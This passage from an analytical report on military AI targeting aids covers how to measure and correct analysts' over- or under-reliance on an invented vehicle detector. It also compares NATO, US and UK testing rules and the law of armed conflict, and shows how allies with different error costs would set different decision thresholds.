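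The analysts' error rate, like the aid's accuracy, depends on the denominator. The eight wrong acceptances are 4 percent of the false flags, 3 percent of all flags and 9 percent of the flags that analysts accept. A commander who wants to know what share of nominated targets is wrong needs the 9 percent figure.

These counts still don't show whether an analyst relied on the aid. She may have accepted a flag because the aid raised it or because she saw the tank herself. To find out, a tester can ask for her judgement, show her the aid's answer, and then let her revise her judgement. If she changes a right answer to a wrong one, the advice misled her.

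To help measure reliance, B's software can also log how long each tile stays open and whether the analyst enlarges it. Four seconds may be enough for a tank on bare sand, so a short time alone proves little. But if an analyst spends four seconds on every tile, including blurred ones of objects under trees, she probably isn't checking. B should look at whether she takes longer over doubtful tiles, and whether she accepts more false flags when she has to hurry.

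B needs to count errors of omission separately, because an analyst can't accept or reject a flag that the aid never raised. B can measure these errors by planting vehicles in the tiles that analysts still have to search, using vehicles that the aid is known to miss.

### Two experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest study in a military setting, surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. They then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters varied whether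 the advice was right and whether the adviser was described as "still undergoing testing" or extensively tested. In some rounds, participants received no advice.

People changed their answer after 23 percent of the advice they received. After AI advice, those who knew least about AI had about a 20 percent chance of switching, compared with 25 percent for people with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. People who got every practice round wrong switched after more than 25 percent of AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right.

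The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because it counts every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right, which are a good use of advice. There were also few people at the expert end, with only 25 participants answering both of the survey's knowledge questions about AI correctly. The finding is still a reason to be careful with short introductory courses, which might make analysts more confident without making them better at spotting errors.

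In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for background and skill.

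Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that people are much more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. The data don't seem to support this. The researchers say they counted trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets who each had five easy rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, would have about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind, and the researchers counted 516. Their count therefore appears to include cadets whose first answer was right and who had no reason to change it when the AI agreed. If so, the 44.4 percent figure doesn't measure how often cadets rejected good advice.

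The cadets' lower rate of automation bias seems better supported, but military training may not be the cause. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. Another possible cause is that the public took the survey in 2022, before chatbots were widespread. The study also put no lives at risk and couldn't measure errors of omission.

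Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of cases when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they believed it was still being tested. The paper presents this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But advice from the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right in the experiment, so the cadets were responding to a claim about testing. This matters to anyone who buys an ally's software. If A tells B's analysts that A's aid is thoroughly tested, they will probably rely on it more, whether or not the claim is true.

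### Why questionnaires are weak evidence

A questionnaire is the cheapest way to study trust, but the West Point experiment shows why B shouldn't depend on one. The cadets and the public reported similar average trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet the public followed wrong advice about twice as often. People's beliefs about AI also didn't predict who would follow wrong advice after the analysis controlled for other differences.

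The average also hid differences in what people believed. Among the public, people who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed were the larger group by 7 points. The cadets were also both more excited about AI and more worried about its dangers, and these two attitudes cancelled out in the average.

Questionnaires are still useful for finding out why people behave as they do. If B's analysts reject good flags, they can say whether they are judging the system by an older version, dislike the display or fear blame for a mistake, which logs can't show.

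### CRiDiT and the trust gap

Some researchers want software to detect misplaced trust while people work. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a test version around a chatbot and tried it on 15 people doing hiring, financial or legal tasks. After each exchange, the software calculates:

Trust gap = estimated human trust − estimated machine trustworthiness

The estimates of the chatbot's trustworthiness and the user's trust both run from 0 to 1. To estimate trustworthiness, the software divides the evidence into shares that support trusting the chatbot, count against it, or could go either way, then adds half the undecided share to the supporting share. At the start, the supporting share was 0.85 and the undecided share was 0.15, which gave an estimate of 0.925. The estimate of the user's trust starts from a questionnaire. After that, it depends mainly on whether the user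 accepts the chatbot's answers, with about 15 percent of the weight on ratings of qualities such as reliability.

The software intervenes when the gap exceeds a set limit in either direction. The limit was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring. A user who seems to trust too much gets a warning to check the output, and one who seems to trust too little is reassured that the system generally performs well. The software can also prompt the chatbot to correct or explain its output.

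In one legal session, a participant's estimated trust began at 0.658 against 0.925 for the machine, a gap of −0.267. Observers who secretly controlled part of the chatbot's behaviour then introduced faults. After the second fault, the estimate for the machine had fallen to 0.492 while the participant's trust was 0.876, a gap of +0.384. At the next step, the participant's trust fell to 0.650 and the gap shrank to +0.158.

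The number is useful for measuring whether a person's behaviour changes when the system gets worse. The human estimate didn't change for 16 of the 25 introduced faults. But the software lowers the machine's estimate before the user sees the faulty answer, so the gap of +0.384 was counted as excessive trust in an answer the participant had not yet read.

The more basic objection is that the two estimates may not share a scale. The machine's estimate started at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general-knowledge benchmark, while the human estimates came from answers on a seven-point scale. All 15 sessions therefore began with a diagnosis of too little trust, before anyone had used the chatbot. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown the two numbers to be comparable. Observers also decided how much each fault should lower the machine's estimate, so that estimate partly reflected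 the researchers' opinion.

Whether B indicates too much trust or too little can depend on which measure of the aid's performance it subtracts. Suppose an analyst rates her trust in the invented aid at 5 out of 7, or 0.67 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If B subtracts the aid's sensitivity of 0.90, the result is 0.23 too little trust. If it subtracts the aid's precision of 0.31, the result is 0.35 too much.

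Ding and colleagues set the strictest limit on the gap for legal tasks so that the software would intervene most often there, but the gaps were smaller in those sessions and it would have intervened least. Overall, the gap exceeded the limit on 103 of 144 steps, far too often for a useful alarm.

B could compare expected and actual performance on the same scale by asking each analyst how many of the next 100 flags will contain a vehicle. If she says 70 and only 31 do, she has overestimated by 39.

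Another approach measures only the consequences of operators' decisions. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) defines miscalibration as the difference between the reward a team could have earned with the best possible decisions and the reward it did earn. If B counts rejecting a real vehicle as five times as bad as accepting a false alarm, its analysts, who make five of the first error and eight of the second each day, lose 5 × 5 + 8 = 33 points a day. A score of zero means the team made the best possible decisions, and no one has to report how much they trust the system. But the measure counts every mistake as miscalibrated trust. An analyst who rejects a correct flag because netting hides the tank loses five points, even though the cause is poor eyesight or a poor image, which correcting her trust won't fix.

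Henrique and Santos also built an algorithm that learns from past results when to trust each team member's opinion, human or machine. On data from three earlier studies, its choices would have earned 10 to 38 percent more reward than the original participants did. Nobody has yet shown that people would follow its advice, and B would first have to work out how far its analysts should trust it.

### Remedies for too much and too little reliance

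Showing a confidence score for each output may improve operators' trust calibration without improving their decisions, as happened in an experiment cited by Henrique and Santos. The same could easily happen with the invented aid. An analyst who sees a low score on a tile full of shadows knows to look harder, but she may be no better than the aid at interpreting the shadows. Scores help most where people can see something the software can't, or can order another picture.

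Explanations and warnings have a poorer record. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which both simplistic and very demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. In the CRiDiT trial, explanations that added background without correcting anything raised the estimate of human trust in seven cases out of ten. The standard warning to check the output, shown on its own, left that estimate unchanged on 21 of 26 occasions. Corrections to the chatbot's answers closed the gap between human trust and the machine's trustworthiness more reliably, but they did this by raising the estimate of trustworthiness and didn't make users more careful. The trial's samples are tiny, and observers chose when to step in, so these results are only suggestive.

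Making people judge for themselves before they see the advice has more support. The research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the most effective designs make users check outputs independently. But both aircraft experiments used this order for everyone, so they can't show how much it helps. Judging first can also make people cling to their first answer, and it takes time. At 72 seconds each, a first judgement on all 10,000 of the invented aid's tiles would take 200 hours. B could instead mix the day's 288 flagged tiles with 288 unflagged ones and hide which are which until the analyst has answered. That would take about 11.5 hours, twice as long as checking the flags alone, so B might reserve this method for flags that could lead to a strike.

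Training on known failures addresses the gap that the Tornado inquiry found. B's analysts should see the aid's worst mistakes, such as tractors it flagged and tanks it missed under trees, and practise on them until they can predict where it will fail. Practice should continue during operations. Airport security software inserts pictures of fake weapons into real X-ray scans to keep screeners alert, and B could do the same with false flags and missed vehicles. Seeing errors regularly might also counter the carelessness that comes with a very accurate aid. B would need to label the planted tiles in the software and remove them before anyone could treat them as targets.

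These measures work only if analysts have time to use them. At 72 seconds a flag, the aid's usual 288 flags take 5.8 hours to check. If an enemy division arrives and flags rise to 1,080, they take 21.6 hours. Without a rule, a commander would probably cut the time for each flag just when a mistake is most likely to lead to a strike. B should limit the number of flags each analyst may clear in a shift, bring in more analysts, and let the least urgent flags wait. Some real targets will escape while they are in the queue. Patriot's crew couldn't slow down, because a real missile would have hit them. For threats that leave only a minute to respond, the safeguards have to be in place beforehand, through the classification criteria and practice with false alarms.

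Too little reliance needs different treatment. Telling people that a system is good seems to do little. CRiDiT's reassurance left the human estimate unchanged on 26 of 38 occasions. That reassurance may not have been justified, since the software's first diagnosis of too little trust was based on a benchmark score. Analysts who remember a bad early version of the invented aid would have better reason to change their minds if they spent a week searching the same tiles as the current version and then saw which vehicles they and the aid had each missed.

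For B, training with planted errors and a limit on tempo look like the best choices because they address causes that the Tornado inquiry identified. Confidence scores are easy enough to add that they are worth including if their probability calibration is good. B shouldn't count explanations as a safeguard until a trial shows that its analysts catch more errors with them than without.

In 2023 the Pentagon's research and engineering office and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation to develop ways of checking that AI systems are trustworthy and that operators' trust in them is justified. The centre has since published a guidebook for developers and testers of autonomous weapons that use machine learning. It covers operators' trust as well as the weapons' reliability. Buyers of decision-support systems would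 have to adapt its advice, because the operators of those systems make the decision themselves.

### Human measures for an acceptance test

B should test its own analysts with the invented aid before it accepts the aid, using sealed tiles and the pace it expects in operations. The test could use these measures:

| Measure | How B obtains it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags accepted | Count accepted flags on tiles with a vehicle | At least 89 percent, with 95 percent confidence |
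| False flags accepted | Count accepted flags on tiles without one | No more than 8 percent, with 95 percent confidence |
| Vehicles found without a flag | Plant vehicles that the aid misses in tiles that analysts must search | As many as similar analysts find without the aid |
| Response to a worse aid | Raise the share of false flags halfway through, without warning | False flags accepted stay within the limit |
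| Checking time | Repeat the test at twice the expected pace | None, but B sets its tempo limit at the fastest pace that meets the other marks |
| Expected precision | Ask how many of the next 100 flags will be correct, in desert and in forest | Within 10 flags of the result in each |

The analysts in the example would meet the first two requirements. B's assurance case already supports the 89 percent, and the analysts' eight wrong acceptances support a claim that they wrongly accept no more than about 7 percent. But if only two analysts made all the decisions, B could infer little about a third, so it should test as many people as it can and look at each person's figures.

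The row about a worse aid follows from what trust calibration means. Benk and Sokol describe the typical test as changing a system's trustworthiness and measuring whether people's reliance changes with it. An analyst who accepts the right number of flags in the first half may have learned a habit that happens to work while the aid is performing well. If she starts checking more carefully when the flags get worse, she is responding to the aid's performance.

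B can add a questionnaire to learn why someone failed the test, but should not pass anyone on the basis of their answers. It should also repeat the test when new analysts arrive, because a certificate based on earlier staff is not evidence about the new ones.

Results from A's analysts can't replace results from B's, because the two groups have different training and habits. B should still ask to see A's results, since its soldiers will be exposed to A's mistakes if A's officers can act on the aid's flags in an area where those soldiers are operating.

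## What national and alliance rules require

In the invented case, nation B chose all its own pass marks, including the 90 percent sensitivity it wants before analysts stop checking every tile and the 8 percent limit on false flags that analysts wrongly accept. No public rule in NATO, the United States or Britain seems to set a minimum accuracy for military AI in general, or a limit on how far accuracy may fall after fielding. The rules cover who may inspect a system, what must be monitored, and who may waive a requirement or accept the remaining risk.

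### NATO's six principles

In 2021 NATO adopted an AI strategy containing six Principles of Responsible Use. Its members committed themselves to follow the principles when they develop AI for defence or consider deploying it:

- Lawfulness: AI complies with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where they apply.
- Responsibility and accountability: people use appropriate judgement and care, and a human is clearly responsible.
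- Explainability and traceability: applications are "appropriately understandable and transparent", and NATO or a member state can review them.
- Reliability: each application has explicit, well-defined uses, and tests cover its safety, security and robustness in those uses throughout its life.
- Governability: people can detect unintended consequences, and can switch a system off if it misbehaves.
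- Bias mitigation: developers and users take active steps to reduce unintended bias in applications and data.

The reliability principle is the most useful to a partner because it ties the evidence to a stated use. If A, B and C belonged to NATO, A could not offer its desert results as proof that the invented aid works under trees. But the principle sets no pass mark. A could define "finding vehicles under trees" as a use, measure 60 percent sensitivity there, and judge that good enough to field the aid. B could call the aid unreliable based on the same result, and both judgments would be consistent with the text. The principle also allows certification by NATO, by a member state or by both, so each of the 32 members could certify differently.

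NATO revised its AI strategy in 2024, after generative AI had become widely available, and called it vital to use such technologies as soon as possible where they apply. It wants to have the main parts of an alliance-wide system of test, evaluation, verification and validation, built on test centres affiliated with its innovation accelerator, DIANA. It also wants more assessment templates and a recommended baseline of good practice in testing and certification. NATO acknowledges that it needs to learn more about which testing services exist, how mature they are and where the skilled testers work. The public summary gives no figures for any of these goals.

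### The missing certification standard

NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, to which each member nominates one expert, is supposed to turn the principles into something an engineer can use. The board met on 7 February 2023 to begin work on a certification standard for responsible AI, due by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). In March 2026, NATO's page about the board still referred to compliance with the standard "once issued", and NATO has given no public sign since then of issuing it. An unpublished version may exist, but as far as the public record shows, the standard was not binding on anyone at the end of 2026.

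NATO plans to apply the finished standard only to the "NATO Enterprise", meaning the alliance's own headquarters, commands and agencies. Member states may adopt it if they wish. It would presumably cover the version of Maven that NATO bought for itself, but an American corps or a British division with its own software could ignore it.

NATO also conceived it as a process standard, which governs how an organisation builds and checks a system rather than how well the system works. In the invented case, the aid could miss 40 percent of vehicles under trees and still earn a process certificate, which might confirm that A had kept its test pictures apart from its training pictures, written down known weaknesses and put someone in charge of changes.

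A process standard would still give B more reason to believe A's figures, and the certificate could stay valid through several versions of the aid, whereas a test result applies to only one. But B would need its own sealed test to learn whether the figures were good enough. The certificate's value also depends heavily on who issues it. For now, the people who run NATO's AI projects periodically assess their own adherence to the principles, and NATO has told the board not to raise "unnecessary barriers" to adoption.

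Technical standards may affect partners sooner, because systems must exchange data to work together. At their 2026 summit in Ankara, NATO members pledged to make new capabilities, including AI models, interoperable. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO's digital arsenal* warns that whoever defines the common standards will control how allies operate and upgrade their forces.

Such a choice can also limit visibility. According to the article, a radar on Link 16, NATO's existing standard for sharing battlefield data, must turn raw echoes into confirmed tracks before sharing them, and it discards echoes it can't identify with confidence. An ally therefore receives the radar's conclusion without most of the evidence. If the partners adopted a similar format for the invented aid, B would get A's flags but no unflagged tiles, so it could not look for misses.

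### American rules for testing

The United States publishes much more detailed rules, but some of them are only advice. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity and information systems, manuals set out what programmes must do, while guidebooks explain how to do it. The guidebook on developmental testing, which includes advice on seeing into models, is therefore not binding.

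DoD Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's rule for operational testing, is compulsory for the programmes it covers. Programme managers must give test organisations the training data and the model's technical specifications. The testers also help shape the contract so that they can obtain the trained model, its settings and access to the developer's computing environment. Testers share one set of test data with the developers and keep a second set that the developers never see. The second set must resemble real operations and include examples unlike those in the training data. This arrangement resembles the sealed test in the invented case, except that the buyer's own testers hold the data.

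The test plan must also contain model cards, short documents that give a model's intended uses, its limits and its results in various conditions. B would find answers to many of its questions for A in an American model card. But the manual gives American test organisations access to such material, and an ally would have to negotiate for it.

The manual's list of measures includes accuracy, precision and recall (also called sensitivity), but each programme sets its own required levels. Each programme also needs a monitoring plan and criteria that will trigger new tests after fielding, though it decides how large a fall in performance is significant. Testers must make timely detection of data drift possible and support the means to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

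Testers also have to examine whether operators can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour and react to it. The manual also covers "the existence of confidence" between the user and the system, which is an odd goal in itself, since Patriot crews in 2003 had plenty of confidence in a system that shot down friendly aircraft.

As issued in December 2024, the manual does not apply to generative AI, because the department considered its test procedures for that technology too immature. The manual would cover the invented detection aid, which learned from labelled pictures, but not the planning aid, which is built on a language model. A partner who hears that a combined system like Maven has passed its operational test should therefore ask which parts the testers examined.

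Test organisations report their findings, but an acquisition official, the milestone decision authority, decides whether to field a system. The manual doesn't require that official to reject a system that gets a poor test report. The Pentagon's director of operational testing must approve departures from the manual, but only for systems on a list that the director's office oversees.

### The 30-day target

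On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy with very different priorities. The memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's current name for the Defense Department, directs the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and makes the ability to do this a "primary procurement criterion". It lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with data sharing, contracting, hiring and the security approvals required to run software on military networks. A Barrier Removal Board, which is to meet monthly, may waive any requirement that is not in statute.

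Hegseth argues that military AI is a race, which a force using models months or years old will lose. He wants operators to try new tools in the field and report back within days, so updates arrive faster than an enemy can adapt. He accepts that this will let some faults through, and judges that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department now treats barriers such as testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", he said in remarks quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

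He has a point about old models. A well-tested model can easily be worse than a lightly tested successor. If a new version would halve the errors of the one in service, every month of further testing leaves people working with twice as many errors as necessary.

Critics reply that the memorandum treats oversight and speed as a direct trade-off, and that it turns safeguards from a minimum requirement into something a programme can bargain away. The earlier War on the Rocks article on testing argued that skipping tests slows adoption. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues more broadly that good oversight provides a strategic advantage. It concedes that Western forces can't keep their current form of human oversight at machine speed, and recommends that they redesign it.

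The critics seem to have the stronger case, mainly because of how the department plans to measure success. The memorandum calls for metrics on deployment speed, usage and mission impact, and says the last two will mostly decide future funding. Speed and usage don't measure accuracy, though mission impact might, depending on how the AI office defines it. A widely used tool that is often wrong could therefore receive more funding than an accurate one that few people have tried.

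The 30-day target leaves both sides some room because the memorandum doesn't specify which tasks a new model must take over by the thirtieth day. A command could meet the target by running the new model in shadow mode, or by using it for first drafts that staff check in full, while keeping the older model for anything that leads to a strike. Testers would also gain time if suppliers gave them a model before its public release.

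The board does not have to tell foreign partners which tests it has waived, so an ally may rely on a manual that the programme did not follow. The memorandum also orders the AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with it, including some that the test manual draws on for its ethical criteria. Future contracts must permit "any lawful use", so suppliers cannot set their own limits, and American law and policy are the only restraints.

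### What Congress has ordered

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), part of the annual defence policy law, requires a team led by the Pentagon's AI chief to write a single assessment framework by 1 June 2027. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, documentation requirements and model validation periods. The defence secretary must then assess every major AI system by 1 January 2028. A deployed system counts as major if it supports military operations or the department's other functions, has at least 500 users a year, and is linked to an information system whose failure would do serious harm. Maven, which has more than 100,000 users, should qualify.

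The law contains no accuracy figure, but it requires the team to set assessment levels according to the risk of each use, so figures could appear in 2027. A detector that helps choose targets would presumably face stricter ones than a program that sorts invoices. The Barrier Removal Board can't waive the duty to assess, because Congress put it in statute. It is less clear whether the board could waive a particular standard that the team writes. Timing is also a difficulty, because a system's language model may change several times between the start of an assessment and the deadline.

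The framework must include a way for the Pentagon to use assessments by other American agencies instead of repeating them. The section has no similar requirement for assessments by allied governments, which matters for a coalition, although the team may add elements of its own.

Congress has been much firmer about where software comes from. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the same law bars the department from using or acquiring AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, though it allows case-by-case waivers. The ban could therefore keep American forces from using a partner's planning aid built on a Chinese model, however well the aid had scored.

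Intelligence agencies, which supply much of the data behind targeting software, have separate duties. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reports that each agency must now track the efficacy, safety and trustworthiness of its AI systems, and that the intelligence community must set testing standards for common AI uses based on their risk.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate draft of the next defence law that would require human supervision, a way to stop the system, records of how it selected targets and a central database of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to confirm that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

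The House Armed Services Committee's version of the bill includes an incident-reporting programme and a framework for deploying models rapidly. Neither had become law by 17 November 2026, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain. The president has ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The directive, last updated in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, as Liang notes, does not clearly define them.

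### Britain and the European Defence Agency

Britain's main rule is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The Ministry of Defence published its first part in November 2024 as a directive, which British defence organisations must follow. It applies five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The directive covers a system from the first idea to disposal and sets no general accuracy figure.

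Its most useful feature for a coalition is probably that each major defence organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for how the organisation applies the principles. Projects with greater ethical risks need approval at a higher level. An ally with doubts about a British system would at least know whom to ask. In the invented case, B would find it much harder to get an answer from A if A had spread this responsibility across a developer, a test office and a headquarters.

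The European Defence Agency's working group on trustworthy AI has gone further than NATO on what should happen after fielding. Its ten-level process includes shadow running for new models and a return to earlier levels after a change, and it is specific enough for an engineer to follow. But it is a recommendation, and each government decides whether its programmes will use it.

### The law of armed conflict

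Every member of a coalition must follow the law of armed conflict, though it can ignore the other members' AI policies. Much of that law is in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 parties, including Britain, Australia and Canada. The United States is not a party, but it accepts many of the same rules as customary law and reviews new weapons under its own policy.

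Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For a weapon that uses AI, the reviewers need test results from the conditions where forces will use it, since a weapon that can distinguish soldiers from civilians in a desert may fail to do so in a city. The article doesn't prescribe a method or a pass mark, or require a state to show the review to its allies.

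It is also uncertain whether Article 36 covers decision-support software. A's lawyers might conclude that the invented aid needs no review because it fires nothing, while C's lawyers might decide that software shaping the choice of targets is part of a method of warfare. The lawyers would also have to decide whether each retrained version counts as a new means of warfare. If every version does, they need fresh test data each time, and if none does, a review could remain in force long after the software it described had been replaced.

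The rules on attacks apply whichever view is right. People who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. If they doubt whether a school or another normally civilian building has a military use, they must presume that it doesn't. They must also not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

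None of these duties can be expressed as a percentage, because each depends on the situation. In the invented case, 9 percent of the targets that B's analysts nominate are wrong. Suppose a commander has a drone overhead and ten minutes to spare. If she attacks based on a flag and a quick look, without using the drone, she has probably failed to do everything feasible, even if only 1 percent of nominations were wrong. Another commander, under fire and with no drone, may have done everything feasible with the same information, but he must still judge whether the remaining doubt is too great to attack.

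The judgement about excessive harm is even harder to express as a number. It involves weighing expected deaths and damage against a military advantage that differs from one target to the next, and an accuracy rate covers neither. The detection rate of Maven's models would also hardly matter in a legal review of the strike on the school in Minab if commanders did approve targets despite warnings that the records needed review. A lawyer would ask whether they could have checked first.

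Test results still matter legally. A commander who knows that the invented aid does badly under trees has less excuse for relying on it there, and a government that chose not to find out cannot easily plead ignorance. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* describes compliance with the law as demanding but relatively well defined, and urges allied governments to agree now on which judgements should stay human. Such an agreement would be a policy choice, and probably a wise one, because the law leaves so much to the person deciding.

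### The rules side by side

| Rule | What must be visible | Accuracy figure | Monitoring after fielding | Who accepts the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's principles | Enough for "appropriate" understanding and for review by NATO or a member state | None | Testing throughout the system's life, and a means of switching it off | A responsible human, whom the text does not identify |
| Operational test manual, Department of Defense | Training data, model specifications and model cards, for American testers | None; each programme sets its own | A monitoring plan, drift detection and triggers for new tests | The acquisition official who decides whether to proceed |
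| 2026 strategy, Department of War | Interfaces, with enough documentation for other developers to connect to them | None; the 30-day target concerns speed | Speed, usage and mission impact | Project leaders, with a board that can waive non-statutory rules |
| Section 1533, U.S. Congress | Documentation still to be specified | Performance standards due by June 2027 | Validation periods due by June 2027 | Not stated |
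| British directive on dependable AI | Records that support approval within the ministry | No general figure | Assurance throughout the system's life | Senior officers and officials, at a level that rises with the risk |
| Law of armed conflict | Nothing that a state must show its allies | None | Feasible checks before every attack | The state for a weapons review, and the commander for an attack |

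Every risk owner identified in the last column belongs to the nation that fields the system. If A's officials accept a 10 percent miss rate, they also accept it for B's soldiers, and they have no duty to ask B. The British Tornado crew were in B's position with Patriot.

### Where the numbers are

A single accuracy threshold for all military AI would do little good. The American manual defines accuracy as the percentage of a model's answers that are correct. By that measure, an aid that never flagged anything would pass almost any threshold. A rule requiring 90 percent precision would forbid using the real aid, which has 31 percent precision, even to choose which tiles to look at first. The right limit on drift varies just as much from task to task.

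The case for letting each programme set its own figures is therefore strong, but keeping those figures from partners who will depend on the system is harder to defend. A programme that follows the American manual should have recorded the performance it requires, the test conditions and the change that would trigger a new test. If A worked under similar rules, B could ask for those three entries without asking for training pictures or model weights.

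B should also ask for a list of every requirement that A waived, with the name of the official who approved each waiver. A may have good reasons to keep some of this secret. But if A has never written the figures down, B would be relying on a system whose maker has not agreed what results would count as failure.

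## How partners with different standards could agree

Suppose A did write its figures down, and B learns that A was willing to accept up to 250 false alarms a day from the hypothetical detection aid. B's government thinks 250 is far too many. It may doubt A's count, or it may believe the count but think each false alarm does more harm than A supposes. A sealed test can settle a doubt about the count, but it can't determine how much weight B should give to a mistaken strike on a farmer.

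### Facts and values

Partners can mistake a disagreement about values for one about facts. If C refuses to use the aid in the forest because A tested only 20 vehicles under trees, A can test 100 more. But more testing would not change C's decision if the real reason is that its parliament would end the mission after one strike on refugees. C's diplomats may not volunteer this reason, since questioning an ally's data is less awkward than discussing their own politics.

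The partners could avoid some of this confusion if each nation wrote down the share of flags it believes are wrong and how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss. They need a test to resolve a disagreement about the share of wrong flags, but they need to negotiate if they disagree about the acceptable number of false alarms.

Allies can also disagree about a target that everyone has identified correctly. According to a War on the Rocks article on human oversight, British targeting doctrine has the legal adviser consider whether forces could lawfully strike a target and the policy adviser consider whether they should. One hypothetical example in the article is an enemy commander who is in a compound near a site of great cultural significance and is in talks with a faction quietly exploring a ceasefire. Allies could be certain who he is and still disagree about whether to strike.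 A rule about confidence wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because it only helps them decide whether a target is what it appears to be.

### How much confidence is enough

Decision theory has a standard rule for choosing a decision threshold. Call the probability that a tile holds a vehicle p, the cost of a false alarm F and the cost of a miss M. If a nation acts on the tile, it raises a false alarm with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p) × F on average. If it does nothing, it misses a vehicle with probability p, which costs p × M on average. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

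Act when p > F ÷ (F + M)

The threshold for acting depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, so nobody has to assign an absolute value to a life or a tank. A nation that thinks a miss is nine times worse should act when the probability is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.1.

The rule works only if the aid's scores are well-calibrated probabilities. If only two in ten tiles scored at 0.5 contain a vehicle, a nation with a threshold of 0.5 will act on many tiles it would have left alone had it known the true odds.

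Partners also have to define "act", because the harm from a false alarm depends on the action taken. Opening a picture of a tractor wastes 72 seconds, but firing on the tractor may kill its driver. In the calculation below, acting on a tile means marking it as a military vehicle on the map a nation's commanders use, before any analyst has checked it.

### Three nations and one detector

In the invented case, A's troops are under fire, and A counts a miss as nine times worse than a false alarm. B counts the two errors as equally bad. C fears that a false mark could lead to a strike on civilians, and counts a false alarm as nine times worse than a miss. The rule gives them thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Here are the results for a normal day with 100 vehicles, with each nation's costs in points:

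| Threshold | Vehicles found | Vehicles missed | False alarms | Cost to A | Cost to B | Cost to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 10 | 198 | 288 | 208 | 1,792 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 380 | 60 | 220 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 70 | 1 | 631 | 71 | 79 |

Nation A's penalty at a threshold of 0.1, for example, is 288 points, from 10 misses at nine points each and 198 false alarms at one point each. Each nation's penalty is lowest at its own threshold. The three nations could therefore agree on every count in the table and still be right, by their own standards, to set the aid differently.

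The aid's usual 90 finds and 198 false alarms come from the threshold of 0.1. If B put every flag on its map, it would apply A's view of how bad each kind of error is, perhaps without knowing it.

If A had to use C's threshold, its penalty for errors would rise from 288 points a day to 631. A would have 197 fewer false alarms, but 60 more vehicles would go unmarked near its troops. Using A's threshold would be even worse for C, raising its penalty to almost 23 times what it is at C's own threshold.

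B's threshold looks like a natural compromise, since it gives A only 92 extra penalty points and C only 141. The two increases can't meaningfully be added together, though, because a point is worth one false alarm to A and one miss to C.

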